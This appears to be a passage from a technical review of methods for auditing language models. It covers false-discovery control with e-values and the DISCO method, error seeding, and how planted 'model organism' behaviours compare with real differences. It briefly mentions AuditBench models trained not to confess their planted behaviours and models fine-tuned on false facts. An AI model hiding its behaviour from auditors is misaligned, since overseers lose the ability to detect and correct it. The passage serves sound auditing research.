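| Repeated-sample probing | Uses fewer categories and draws several responses per query | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive red teaming | Writes small batches of unusual queries, each based on earlier responses | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Investigator agent | Keeps a log of all queries and responses to plan the next ones | 0.27 | 0.53 |

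Madras and colleagues say these rates range from 0.4 to nearly 1, which they consider too high for any use where reliability is essential. The lower figure matches the investigator agent's average over text and image tasks.

The methods that adapt their queries to earlier responses did best on average, but the results also depend on the language model that runs the search. On Word Count, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The investigator agent's FDR was instead lower with Gemini (0.19) than with Claude (0.45). A method's FDR with one language model may therefore be weak evidence of its FDR with another.

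Part of the problem may be that the methods apparently treated the maximum number of hypotheses as a target. The instructions asked for "up to" a certain number, and four of the five methods reported an average of 7.5 per run on the text tasks, although the number that held up varied from about one to four.

### Turning replications into a false discovery rate

To estimate how many findings were false, the researchers tried to replicate each one. They gave a new session of the language model that had found it the text of the hypothesis but not the earlier evidence, and told the model to look for counterexamples as well as support. The model wrote 100 queries, collected the target's responses and ran a statistical test.

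The simplest estimate counts a finding as true if the new p-value is at most 0.05 and as false otherwise. This rule misclassifies weak effects. Suppose the hypothesis is that a behaviour occurs more than 10% of the time. It passes if the behaviour appears in at least 16 of the 100 responses. If the true rate is 15%, the hypothesis is correct but passes only 43% of the time. A false hypothesis can also pass, up to 5% of the time.

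The researchers' main measure, the Storey estimator, avoids classifying individual findings. When a hypothesis is exactly at its null value, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of such p-values exceed 0.5. Real effects rarely produce p-values that high. The number of false findings is therefore about twice the number of p-values above 0.5. For a list of *R* findings, the estimated false share is

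$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{number of } p_i > 0.5}{0.5\,R}\right)$$

Suppose a list has 20 findings and four have p-values above 0.5. The estimate is then 8 false findings, or 40%. The first rule might give 50% for the same list, because it would reject 7.6 of the 8 false findings on average and might also reject two or three real effects that were too weak to pass.

Madras and colleagues adjust the formula slightly because a count out of 100 can produce only certain p-values. They count a p-value just above 0.5 as a fraction of a case.

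The Storey estimator has the opposite weakness when hypotheses are the reverse of the truth, because it overestimates the share of false findings. One image model generated the hypothesis that its own accuracy on complex mirror patterns falls below 90%. In the replication, it succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, which gives a p-value of 1. Findings this wrong always have p-values above 0.5, so the estimator counts each one twice. If 8 of 20 findings were this wrong, it would put the false share at 80% instead of 40%.

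The two estimates mostly agree on average, and these weaknesses could explain the differences. On the text tasks, the investigator agent's FDR was 0.38 by the threshold rule and 0.27 by the Storey estimator. That gap would make sense if some of the agent's failed findings were weak but real. For self-report, the threshold rule gave 0.84 and the Storey estimator gave 0.93, as expected if the target often described the reverse of what it does.

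Short lists make both estimates noisy. In a list of eight findings, a single p-value above 0.5 adds 25 percentage points to the Storey estimate. An average over many runs is much more reliable than the estimate for any one list.

### What a successful replication leaves open

Replication can repeat the original error, because the same language model ran the search and the replication and could misread the data the same way in both. This is less of a concern for Word Count, Hedging and Symmetry, where programs count words, look up hedging terms or compare pixels. In Cats and Handedness, a model classifies the images. If it tended to label unclear pictures of athletes as right-handed, every replication could confirm a false difference in handedness between sports and everyday activities.

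The prompts are another shared source of error, because the same language model wrote them for both stages. One verified finding is that prompts for gentle, patient or docile cats produce more orange cats than prompts for aggressive, angry or hissing ones, but a person might describe a gentle cat differently. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not hold for prompts generated another way and leave this question to future work.

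If a hypothesis is vague, the replicating model has to choose the test and the baseline itself. It may test a different claim from the one the generator proposed, and a failed replication would then be weak evidence against the original finding. To reduce this risk, the researchers asked for hypotheses that specify how to measure the behaviour. Some methods still produced claims that nobody could test with the available material, such as a comparison of vertical and horizontal mirror lines in a task that had only vertical ones.

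### How e-values and eBH control false discoveries

Madras and colleagues add a statistical filter to the heuristic methods to lower the FDR. The filter uses e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the money a player has after betting one dollar against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the player ends with at most one dollar on average, so ending with 50 dollars is good evidence that it is false.

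The researchers convert each p-value into an e-value with the formula

$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}$$

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses in advance. Smaller values correspond to more aggressive bets. With κ at 0.5, the formula becomes $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a behaviour occurs 25% of the time, and it appears in 15 of 30 responses. The p-value is about 0.003 and the e-value about 9.5.

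The main advantage of e-values is that a tester can multiply them as new evidence arrives. If a second batch of 30 responses gives the same result, the combined e-value is about 91, and combined e-values still average at most 1 under the null hypothesis. P-values can't be combined this way, because two unremarkable p-values of 0.3 multiply to 0.09, and a few more would make the product look significant even if the null hypothesis were true.

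The eBH procedure decides which hypotheses to report. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest and let $E_{[k]}$ be the one at rank *k*. For a pool of *K* hypotheses and a level of α, find the largest *k* for which

$$E_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

and report the top *k* hypotheses. Suppose the four largest e-values are 150, 90, 70 and 40, the rest are below 5, and the level is 10%. The table compares a pool of 20 hypotheses with a declared pool of 40.

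| Rank | e-value | Needed with a pool of 20 | Needed with a pool of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 70 | 66.7 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

With a pool of 20, the third e-value meets its threshold, so eBH reports the top three hypotheses, even though the first two miss their own thresholds. With the same e-values and a declared pool of 40, none meets its threshold and eBH reports nothing. A search that tested only 20 hypotheses but declared room for 40 would lose all three discoveries solely because of the unused places.

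The proof that eBH controls the FDR is short. If the procedure reports *R* hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, which means that $1/R \le \alpha E/K$. Adding this up over the false hypotheses on the list gives

$$\text{false share} \le \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{\text{false } h} E_h$$

There are at most *K* false hypotheses, and each of their e-values averages at most 1, so the right-hand side averages at most α. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even if the e-values depend on one another. The guarantee therefore holds however much the hypotheses overlap, unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's guarantee.

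### What the filter costs

The filtered versions of the heuristic methods use half of their queries to search for hypotheses and the other half to collect new responses for testing them. Filtering reduced the estimated FDR to between 0 and 0.02 on the text tasks and between 0.07 and 0.19 on the image tasks, against a target of 0.10.

The rates above the target don't contradict the proof, because the proof covers the test that the filter ran, while the estimate depends on how the replicating model interpreted the hypothesis. Most of the excess came from Handedness, where filtered self-report had an estimated FDR of 0.29. Madras and colleagues suspect that their prompts for the heuristic methods did not always produce valid, testable hypotheses.

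The filter removes an average of 36% of true discoveries, but in the investigator agent's runs it removed more false discoveries than true ones. On the text tasks, the agent reported 7.5 hypotheses per run without the filter, and 4.0 of them passed the replication. With the filter, it reported 3.2, and 3.0 passed. The filter therefore removed about 3.3 hypotheses per run that would have failed and one that would have passed. On the image tasks, it removed about 4.2 that would have failed and 1.2 that would have passed.

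Some of this loss comes from giving up half of the search budget, and some comes from spreading the remaining queries over every candidate. On Word Count, a run has 900 queries, so each hypothesis in a list of eight would get about 56 test queries, regardless of how promising it looked.

### DISCO: setting the threshold after the search

The researchers developed a method called DISCO to recover some of the lost discoveries. It doesn't need to declare the size of the pool in advance, because it sets the eBH threshold according to the number of hypotheses it actually tested. It also tests hypotheses during the search, in rounds:

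1. A language model proposes a new hypothesis or chooses an earlier one that needs more evidence.
2. Before the first round on a hypothesis, the system fixes the statistical test and the baseline.
3. A separate session writes a batch of 20 to 50 queries without seeing any earlier responses.
4. The test gives a p-value, which the system converts to an e-value and multiplies into the hypothesis's running total.
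5. The system stops testing a hypothesis if its total reaches 50, falls below 0.99, or has gone through three rounds.
6. When the queries run out, eBH chooses which hypotheses to report.

Using the observed number of hypotheses as *K* in ordinary eBH isn't safe, because the proof treats *K* as fixed. Suppose the first batch favors a false hypothesis by chance. A search that adapts to this result may test that hypothesis for several more rounds and test fewer others. *K* would then be small, and the threshold low, just when a false hypothesis has a high e-value.

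DISCO breaks this link by giving the model that chooses hypotheses only broad categories of evidence, such as weak, moderate or strong, and never the responses or exact totals. Once the category is known, a false hypothesis's exact e-value has no further influence on how many others the search tests. The proof also requires a known distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis and a target whose responses don't depend on earlier queries. A model with no memory between queries meets the last condition, but a system that stores information about users or changes during the test might not.

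With two categories, below the ceiling and at or above it, the guarantee before a run begins is

$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha E_A + \bar{K} P_H$$

Here $P_H$ is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches the ceiling, and $\bar{K}$ is the most hypotheses the budget allows. $E_A$ is the average e-value of false hypotheses that stay below the ceiling, maximized over the possible numbers of rounds. With $\bar{K}$ = 30, an eBH level of 5%, a ceiling of 200 and κ = 0.5, the bound is 5.2%. With a ceiling of 50 and more aggressive bets, the bound rises to 12%, so DISCO would have to run eBH at a stricter level to compensate.

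In the experiments, the researchers used a bound, calculated after each run, that limits the false discovery rate (FDR) to 10% if no false hypothesis has reached the ceiling. They expect this condition to hold about 97% of the time. If the whole list were false in the remaining 3%, the overall FDR could reach about 13%.

### How much DISCO gains

Madras and colleagues compared DISCO with two similar methods that also search in rounds. BUW-EBH fixes the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. Type-I error control reports any hypothesis whose e-value passes 10, however many it tests, and so has no FDR guarantee. The table gives the average number of findings per run that passed replication and the estimated FDR.

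| Method | Text: true findings | Text: FDR | Image: true findings | Image: FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| BUW-EBH | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| Type-I error control | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |

DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than BUW-EBH, and more than the unfiltered investigator agent. A low FDR did not require fewer true discoveries on these tasks. Testing during the search probably helps, because the system can drop a weak hypothesis after one batch and use the remaining queries elsewhere.

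It is less clear how much of the gain comes from adjusting to the number of hypotheses. The DISCO figures average two versions. The model that chooses hypotheses receives only the broad categories in one version, and exact e-values and summaries of the responses in the other, as in BUW-EBH. On the text tasks, the restricted version had 8.9 true findings and the full-information version had 5.3. The full-information version is the fairer comparison with BUW-EBH, which had 4.4, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. On the image tasks, the full-information version kept most of DISCO's advantage, with 6.8 true findings against 4.1 for BUW-EBH.

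Counting true findings can also make a search look broader than it is. In Handedness, DISCO had 13.2 true findings from at most 20 rounds, but "favours the right hand in tennis" and "favours the right hand in baseball" would count as two findings even though they describe the same bias. The instructions discourage such close variants, but the score doesn't merge them.

DISCO had no real advantage on Symmetry, where it found 1.05 true patterns per run, against 1.00 for BUW-EBH and 2.25 for the unfiltered investigator agent. A statistical filter can't help if the search doesn't propose good hypotheses, and the researchers suggest that language models are worse at guessing where to look in this unusual task.

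### A simulation with planted behaviours

Replication can't reveal the patterns that a method missed, so Madras and colleagues measured these in a simulation where they planted the behaviours. Each hypothesis is a point in a space with several dimensions, and each behaviour is a region of it. A query returns 1 or 0. The chance of a 1 is highest at the centre of a behaviour and falls to a baseline of 25% as distance from the centre increases.

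A discovery is false if its point has only the baseline rate, so the researchers could calculate the false discovery rate (FDR) without replication. They could also calculate a form of recall called coverage, which is the share of planted behaviours in which a method made at least one discovery.

They tuned each method for the highest coverage and then ran it 1,000 times with a new random seed, at levels of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. DISCO and BUW-EBH kept the FDR below the chosen level every time, and DISCO had higher coverage than BUW-EBH. Type-I error control had the highest coverage, but its FDR exceeded the chosen level.

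The last result differs from the tests on real models, where type-I error control had an FDR of only 0.01, probably because a different share of the tested hypotheses was true. At a threshold of 10, up to 10% of false hypotheses can pass. If a search tests 20 hypotheses and finds all 10 true ones, it may also report one false one, so 9% of its findings would be false. If it tests 200 hypotheses and finds the same 10, it may report 19 false ones, and 66% of its findings would be false. Language models may have proposed mostly plausible hypotheses about recipes and cats, while the planted behaviours in the simulation were sparse. A method that looks reliable on familiar tasks could therefore fail when true patterns are rare.

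Coverage was low in absolute terms for all the methods. The researchers had deliberately made the search difficult, so this doesn't predict how much DISCO would miss in a real model. But it shows that a method can keep nearly all false findings off its list and still miss most of the true ones. The simulation also involves no language, so it has no vague hypotheses and no judge that could misread a response. It tests only the search and the statistics.

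### Choosing between false and missed findings

How strict a filter should be depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For the investigator agent on the text tasks, eBH removed about three findings that would have failed for each one that would have passed. If a developer can check a finding in ten minutes and missing a behaviour could be dangerous, they should keep the unfiltered list. The filter is the better choice if nobody will check the findings before acting on them.

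For DISCO, the level made little difference. Lowering it from 10% to 2.5% reduced true findings from 7.1 to 6.6 on the text tasks and from 6.9 to 6.7 on the image tasks. Most of the patterns it reported had strong enough evidence to pass either threshold. Better hypotheses or more queries would probably reduce missed findings more than a looser threshold.

A generator also doesn't have to discard the hypotheses that fail. It could report those that pass at 10% as findings and list the others separately as leads that need more evidence.

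## Whether results on planted differences carry over to unplanted ones

Suppose a generator reports 12 of 20 planted differences, a recall of 60%, along with 30 real differences that nobody planted. If it finds real differences at the same rate as planted ones, those 30 are 60% of all the real differences, so there are 50 and it missed 20. If it finds them only half as often, the 30 are 30% of the total, so there are 100 and it missed 70.

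As a formula, let *S* be the number of plants, *s* the number of plants found and *n* the number of real differences found. Let *k* be recall on real differences divided by recall on plants. The estimated number of real differences is

$$\hat N = \frac{n}{k \cdot s/S}$$

A planted-difference benchmark supplies $s/S$ but not *k*. Without *k*, nobody can tell whether the generator in this example missed 20 differences or 70.

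### Error seeding in software testing

This estimate comes from error seeding, a software testing method that Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in the early 1970s. Someone adds known errors to a program, and testers search it without knowing which errors are artificial. If the testers find 60% of the artificial errors, the engineers assume they have also found about 60% of the real ones.

The usual objection is that *k* may not be 1. Artificial errors may be simpler than real ones, because it is easier to swap a plus sign for a minus sign than to imitate a programmer's misunderstanding of what the program should do. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that errors seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while errors made by small automatic changes to the code were similar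 to real ones.

The estimate is uncertain even when *k* is 1. If 12 of 20 plants are found, the 95% interval for recall runs from 39% to 78%, which puts the number of real differences between 38 and 78. The estimate also depends on the 30 reported differences being true and distinct. If six are false or duplicates, it drops from 50 to 40.

Two generators can be used to estimate the total number of real differences without planting any, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one generator reports 30 real differences, another reports 25, and 15 are on both lists. The first generator found 15 of the second one's 25, or 60%. If its 30 differences are also 60% of the total, the total is again 50. This assumes that the two generators find differences independently. Two language models that read the same texts will probably both notice the conspicuous differences and miss the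 subtle ones. Their lists then overlap too much, and the estimate is too low.

### Why planted differences may be easier or harder to find

A tester usually starts with a phrase, such as "is sports-related", and creates data to fit it, so a short correct answer is guaranteed to exist. An unplanted difference may have no short description, or may consist of several small changes that only make sense together.

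Most planted differences also have a single cause, such as one persona or one set of training documents, that pushes all the relevant responses in the same direction. A new release of a commercial model probably reflects many changes to its data and training, and some of their effects may partly cancel out.

Language models often write the planted texts, and may express the assigned trait more plainly than people would. If the proposer is a similar model, it may describe the trait in the tester's own words. Accuracy was higher on the human-written articles in the *New York Times* version of SynD5, which doesn't support this worry, but the categories there were also broader, which could explain the higher accuracy.

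Testers choose how strong a plant is, and they have good reason to make it strong, because a benchmark needs evidence that the planted behaviour exists. They drop plants that don't show up clearly, which is why Pope and colleagues kept only 36 of 135 personas. Differences between two real models aren't filtered this way, so the weak ones remain.

Some planted differences are harder to find than most unplanted ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess to their planted behaviors, and few unplanted side effects would come with such training. The Gemma model that assumes the user is a woman is an even clearer case, since Kempf and colleagues found no sign of this assumption even on the 513 most suitable of 19,855 real user prompts. If a benchmark counts failing to find such a difference as a miss, the generator's recall will be lower than it would be on differences that users could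 notice.

Researchers who look for groups of images on which a classifier fails met this problem earlier. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested their method, Domino, on 1,235 groups with known errors, and it identified 36% of the groups. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built SpotCheck, which trains classifiers with known blind spots on synthetic images. They found that a method's success depends on how many blind spots a classifier has and which features define them, and they checked their findings on real photographs. That check helps rule out the possibility that the findings are due to the synthetic images, but it doesn't measure recall on natural errors.

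### Traces that narrow training leaves inside a model

The best direct evidence that differences planted by training are unusual comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies 33 "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. All were narrowly fine-tuned, meaning they had extra training on one kind of material, such as documents with false facts about baking cakes.

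Their method compares the internal activity of the fine-tuned model with that of the original while both read text that has nothing to do with the training:

1. They run both models on 10,000 random texts from the web and record the activity in a middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. At each position *j*, they subtract the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the texts. This gives a vector, $\bar\delta_j$.
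3. They translate the vector into the words it is most closely associated with.
4. They also add a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activity while it writes, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.

Between 20% and 80% of the top words in the average over random texts were relevant to the training material. If training on cakes affected only responses about cakes, that average should contain little about cakes. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments". For a model that had learned to prefer cats from nothing but sequences of numbers, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

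The researchers then gave these results to an investigator agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. They graded its description of the training from 1 to 5. A 2 generally required the broad topic, and a 4 required specific details.

| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
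| Activity differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Responses only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Training on a moderately narrow subject left weaker traces of this kind, and ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or none. The agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared some of the narrowly trained models with versions from before any chat training, even though the difference then included all the effects of chat training. The narrow material had left much stronger traces than the broad material.

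They attribute this to overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that subject whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced each fine-tuned model's activity along the vector with the original model's. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, as the explanation implies.

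These traces make planted differences easier to find for methods that can examine a model's internal activity. Generators that compare texts can't use the traces, and neither can the SAE methods of Jiang, Kempf and their colleagues, which process the texts with a separate reader model. An agent that had only the models' responses did poorly on the same plants, so *k* depends on the generator as well as the plant. On a benchmark of narrowly trained models, a method with internal access could therefore outperform a text-based generator by a margin that would shrink or disappear on unplanted differences.

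### Attempts to make trained plants more realistic

Minder and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary web text into the training material as a remedy. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about false facts already weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 web texts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. But in the smallest Llama model, 4,000 web texts removed the traces and also made the model less likely to adopt the false facts. Some of the lost readability may therefore come from weaker planted behaviour rather than more realistic training.

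Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated these two explanations by keeping the strength of the behaviour about equal. They trained small models of about a billion parameters to show one of three harmless quirks: giving false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version's.

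That reference version imitates how a quirk might arise in practice. The developers of OLMo, an open model, have published the data from each stage of its training, including one that uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Szablewski and colleagues repeated this stage with some of the data altered to favour the quirk, so the model acquired the quirk during its ordinary training. The other six versions added the quirk afterwards, as most benchmarks do.

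The researchers tried to read the quirks with four techniques that examine internal activity. Success varied greatly between versions, though the quirks were about equally strong. The version with altered original data was often among the hardest to read, and models trained to imitate the responses of another model with the quirk were generally harder still. Otherwise, no training method, with or without mixed-in data, consistently made reading easier or harder across quirks, techniques and models.

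AuditBench also found large differences by training method, but it did not match the strength of the behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that the planting method itself affects recall, although it comes from very small models and only three quirks.

A text-based generator may also have little evidence to work with. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, their trained models showed it in an average of 0.14% of responses, so a generator that read 1,000 such responses would see it once or twice. For most versions, a language model that read ordinary responses learned almost nothing about the quirk.

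Researchers disagree on how to make plants realistic. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) advises against mixing in chat data. It instead recommends training on pairs of better and worse responses, then averaging the resulting weights with those of the original model. The two recommendations don't strictly contradict each other, because Minder and colleagues mixed in web text, while the later paper studied medical models and chat data.

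Both approaches lack a natural behaviour to compare with. *How to train your model organism* uses several measures as proxies for realism and finds that they correlate with how easily a model can be audited. It acknowledges that these correlations don't establish causation, and that trainers could optimise for the proxies without making the models more realistic. A plant that is harder to read isn't necessarily closer to a real side effect, and making plants too hard to read would push *k* above 1.

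### What D5 found in real corpora

Testers can also run a generator on data with no planted differences and check what it reports. Zhong and colleagues did this with OpenD5, a collection of 675 real problems from fields such as business, politics and health. Their D5 system produced 3,296 discoveries, each of which had passed the system's own statistical test.

Checking all the discoveries with crowdworkers would have cost too much, so the researchers picked 21 that were relevant and representative, needed no expert knowledge to judge, and seemed likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts. The crowdworkers' judgments supported 13 of the 21 at a false discovery rate of 10%.

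The 62% pass rate is not an estimate of the system's precision. The researchers picked discoveries they expected to pass, so the other 3,275 may well be worse. But a sample of fewer than 200 texts can miss a weak but real difference, so some of the eight that failed may be true.

For five of the 13, the paper's main text gives both the validity that the system's own validator estimated and the validity according to crowdworkers:

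| Difference found | Validator | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's speeches on immigrants argue more often for fair treatment than Trump's | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Trump's refer more often to illegal immigrants as criminals | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| One language model makes more of its errors on informal text than another | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Reviews of an airline's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often | 0.38 | 0.16 |
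| Women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The validator's estimate is higher in every row, and on average more than twice as high. One possible reason is that the system estimated validity on the same half of the data it had used to generate its hypotheses. It also kept only hypotheses with strong results, which tends to produce overestimates.

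The crowdworkers' scale may also make differences look smaller than they are. "Likely yes" counts as 0.75 and "likely no" as 0.25. If workers gave only these two answers and were always right, a true validity of 0.32 would be measured as 0.16.

Across the discoveries, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71. If this correlation was calculated on the 13 discoveries that passed, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.9. The validator is therefore useful for deciding which discoveries to check first, but not for judging how large a difference is.

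Even the crowdworkers' verdicts can be wrong. Zhong and colleagues warn that workers who associate women's activities with family might judge that a text mentions family when it doesn't, which would produce a false difference between men and women.

SynD5's weakest target differences have a validity of 0.6, well above both estimates for each of the five real differences in the table. A difference with a validity of 0.1 is much harder to notice in a small sample than one of 0.6, so a system's recall on SynD5 could greatly overstate its recall on differences as weak as these five. These examples show that a useful difference can be far weaker than any SynD5 tests, though five hand-picked examples can't show how strong real differences usually are.

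### Three real changes to language models

Pope and colleagues used the same pipeline on planted personas and on three real changes to models:

- **Reasoning distillation.** DeepSeek had trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on a large collection of reasoning traces from its R1 model.
- **Knowledge editing.** The researchers changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by directly altering its weights.
- **Unlearning.** Other researchers had trained a copy of Llama 2 7B to forget the Harry Potter books.

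The experiment used three prompt banks for each change: the full set of 135 persona traits; BOLD, a set of text openings about people and other subjects for models to continue; and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed validation, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Persona prompts (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
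|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

With planted personas, nearly 99% of hypotheses passed. On persona prompts, the pass rates for the real changes were 80%, 30% and 0%. The gap between planted and real differences is large for the same pipeline, although these rates do not measure recall.

The pipeline's findings depended on the prompts as well as on the change to the model. For the unlearned model, it validated no hypotheses on 135 groups of persona prompts but about 10 of 50 on BOLD. When completing texts about people, the unlearned model tended to leave blanks, give vague answers or assign the wrong roles. A user who had tried only the persona prompts might have concluded that unlearning had no side effects.

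Pope and colleagues argue that the pipeline distinguishes large changes from subtle ones, but which change looks larger depends on the prompt bank. On persona prompts, reasoning distillation produced far more validated hypotheses than the ten edits. On BOLD, the edits produced 37 and distillation produced 25, and the average AUC was almost the same.

This is another reason to expect lower recall on real differences than in the persona test, where the prompts came from the same list as the planted traits.

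The counts can't go directly into the seeding formula either, because the 108 hypotheses come from 108 groups of prompts and many describe the same change. The researchers' summary for reasoning distillation has three main themes: the altered model stays on task, identifies as an AI without personal goals, and avoids harm more consistently. Using 108 for *n* would greatly overstate how many differences the pipeline had found, and therefore how many it had missed.

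One of the pipeline's findings has outside support. After the knowledge edits, the model often drifted into politics related to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, Albania's capital. The pipeline wasn't given the list of edits, so this match is good evidence that it detected a real side effect. Its other finding, that the edited model more readily justifies harm or deception, has no such obvious link to the edits and depends more on the discriminator.

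### Comparing models from different developers and releases

Jiang and colleagues compared their SAE method with two language-model methods on real models. In three of the comparisons, they looked for what set one model apart from nine others. They found, for example, that xAI's Grok-4 asks about ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the others. One riddle described eggs in a carton but ended with a question about how many had left "the basket", and Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket.

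According to a judge model, the SAE method's hypotheses described larger differences on average. In comparisons of one model with nine others, more of the SAE method's hypotheses also passed the judge's check, and they applied to a larger share of the target model's distinctive responses. In comparisons of two sets of responses, the methods were about equal in how many hypotheses passed, and the SAE method's hypotheses applied to an equal or slightly smaller share of responses.

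This ranking isn't comparable with the results on known differences. The tests on film genres and tones of voice compared the SAE method with GPT-5. The tests on real models compared it with methods that used Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the differences within each set of responses to a prompt, then summarised or clustered the lists. The SAE method was also scored on the labels of single features in the tests on known differences, but on finished hypotheses in the tests on real models.

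Kempf and colleagues used the same two generators on their fine-tuned models and on the Gemini releases. On the fine-tuned models, both methods' hypotheses averaged above 87% accuracy. On the Gemini releases, average accuracy fell to 72.3% for the SAE method and 63.4% for the language-model method.

Most of the accurate hypotheses about the fine-tuned models described side effects rather than the planted difference, so this result does not show a drop from planted to unplanted differences. Narrow training seems to make its side effects easy to detect also, so a fine-tuned model may be a poor substitute for a new release even when the tester scores only unplanted differences.

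### Do generators keep their rank?

A developer choosing the better of two generators doesn't need to know *k*, only that the generator with higher recall on planted differences also has higher recall on real ones. No study has tested this directly, because recall on real differences is unknown. A few studies have compared the same methods on both kinds of data using other measures.

| Comparison | With plants | Without plants | Same order? |
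|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues: D5 with and without the user's goal | More correct answers with the goal | More relevant hypotheses with the goal | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues: SAE and language model, features that occur together | SAE more reliable | SAE's pairs better supported | Yes |
| Madras and colleagues: DISCO and BUW-EBH | DISCO found more planted behaviours | DISCO had more findings that passed replication | Yes |
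| Kempf and colleagues: SAE and language model, differences between models | Each found one of two plants | SAE more accurate | No order with plants |

The first row compares two versions of one system, one whose proposer had the goal and one whose proposer did not. On OpenD5, three of the researchers rated hypotheses without knowing which version had produced them. They judged 79% relevant with the goal and 52% without it. Crowdworkers' average scores were much closer, at 1.56 and 1.44 out of 2. Relevance is only part of what SynD5 measures, since a relevant hypothesis can still be false.

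The second row concerns features that tend to occur in the same text, such as the planted combination of Croatian and emojis. On 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 documents from the Pile, a judge model measured how strongly the features in each reported pair were associated. Pairs from the SAE method were generally more strongly associated than those from the language model. But this test favours the SAE method, which selects pairs for strong association, the same property the judge measured.

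Three agreements are weak evidence. Each row compares two methods, so planted and unplanted results would rank them in the same order half the time by chance, and all three rows would agree one time in eight. The planted test in the third row was also a simulation that involved no language.

Rankings on real differences also depend on the measure. Kempf and colleagues separate a hypothesis's frequency *f*, the share of response pairs in which the behaviour appears, from its accuracy *a*, the share of those in which the judge attributes it to the right model. A measure like the one Jiang and colleagues use combines the two:

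$$d = f(2a - 1)$$

For the claim that the Gemini preview uses more tables, *f* is 11.4% and *a* is 96.5%, so *d* is 0.11. For the claim that it uses clear headings and sections, *f* is 87.4% and *a* is 70%, so *d* is 0.35. The claim about tables is much more accurate, but the claim about headings scores about three times as high on the combined measure. The ranking of two generators that specialise in these two kinds of claim would therefore depend on which score the tester reports.

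### Using documented changes to estimate *k*

Some real differences have a known cause even though nobody planted them for a test. Jiang and colleagues found one in Tulu 3, a model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, the SAE method linked mathematical prompts to the word "hope" in the responses, many of which contained the phrase "I hope it is correct." The language-model method missed this link.

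The researchers then tested the models on new prompts. Tulu 3 used the phrase, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never did. Tulu 3 even used it in some programming answers, mostly when the question had several parts and mentioned a character. According to the developers' paper, the phrase came from a formatting instruction they had given to the model that wrote the training data.

A collection of such cases would give testers a rough estimate of *k*. If a generator found 12 of 40 documented changes (30% recall) and 60% of planted differences, *k* would be 0.5. Documented changes are probably easier to find than real differences in general, because someone had to notice or intend them before writing them down. If so, *k* would be lower for differences that nobody knows about.
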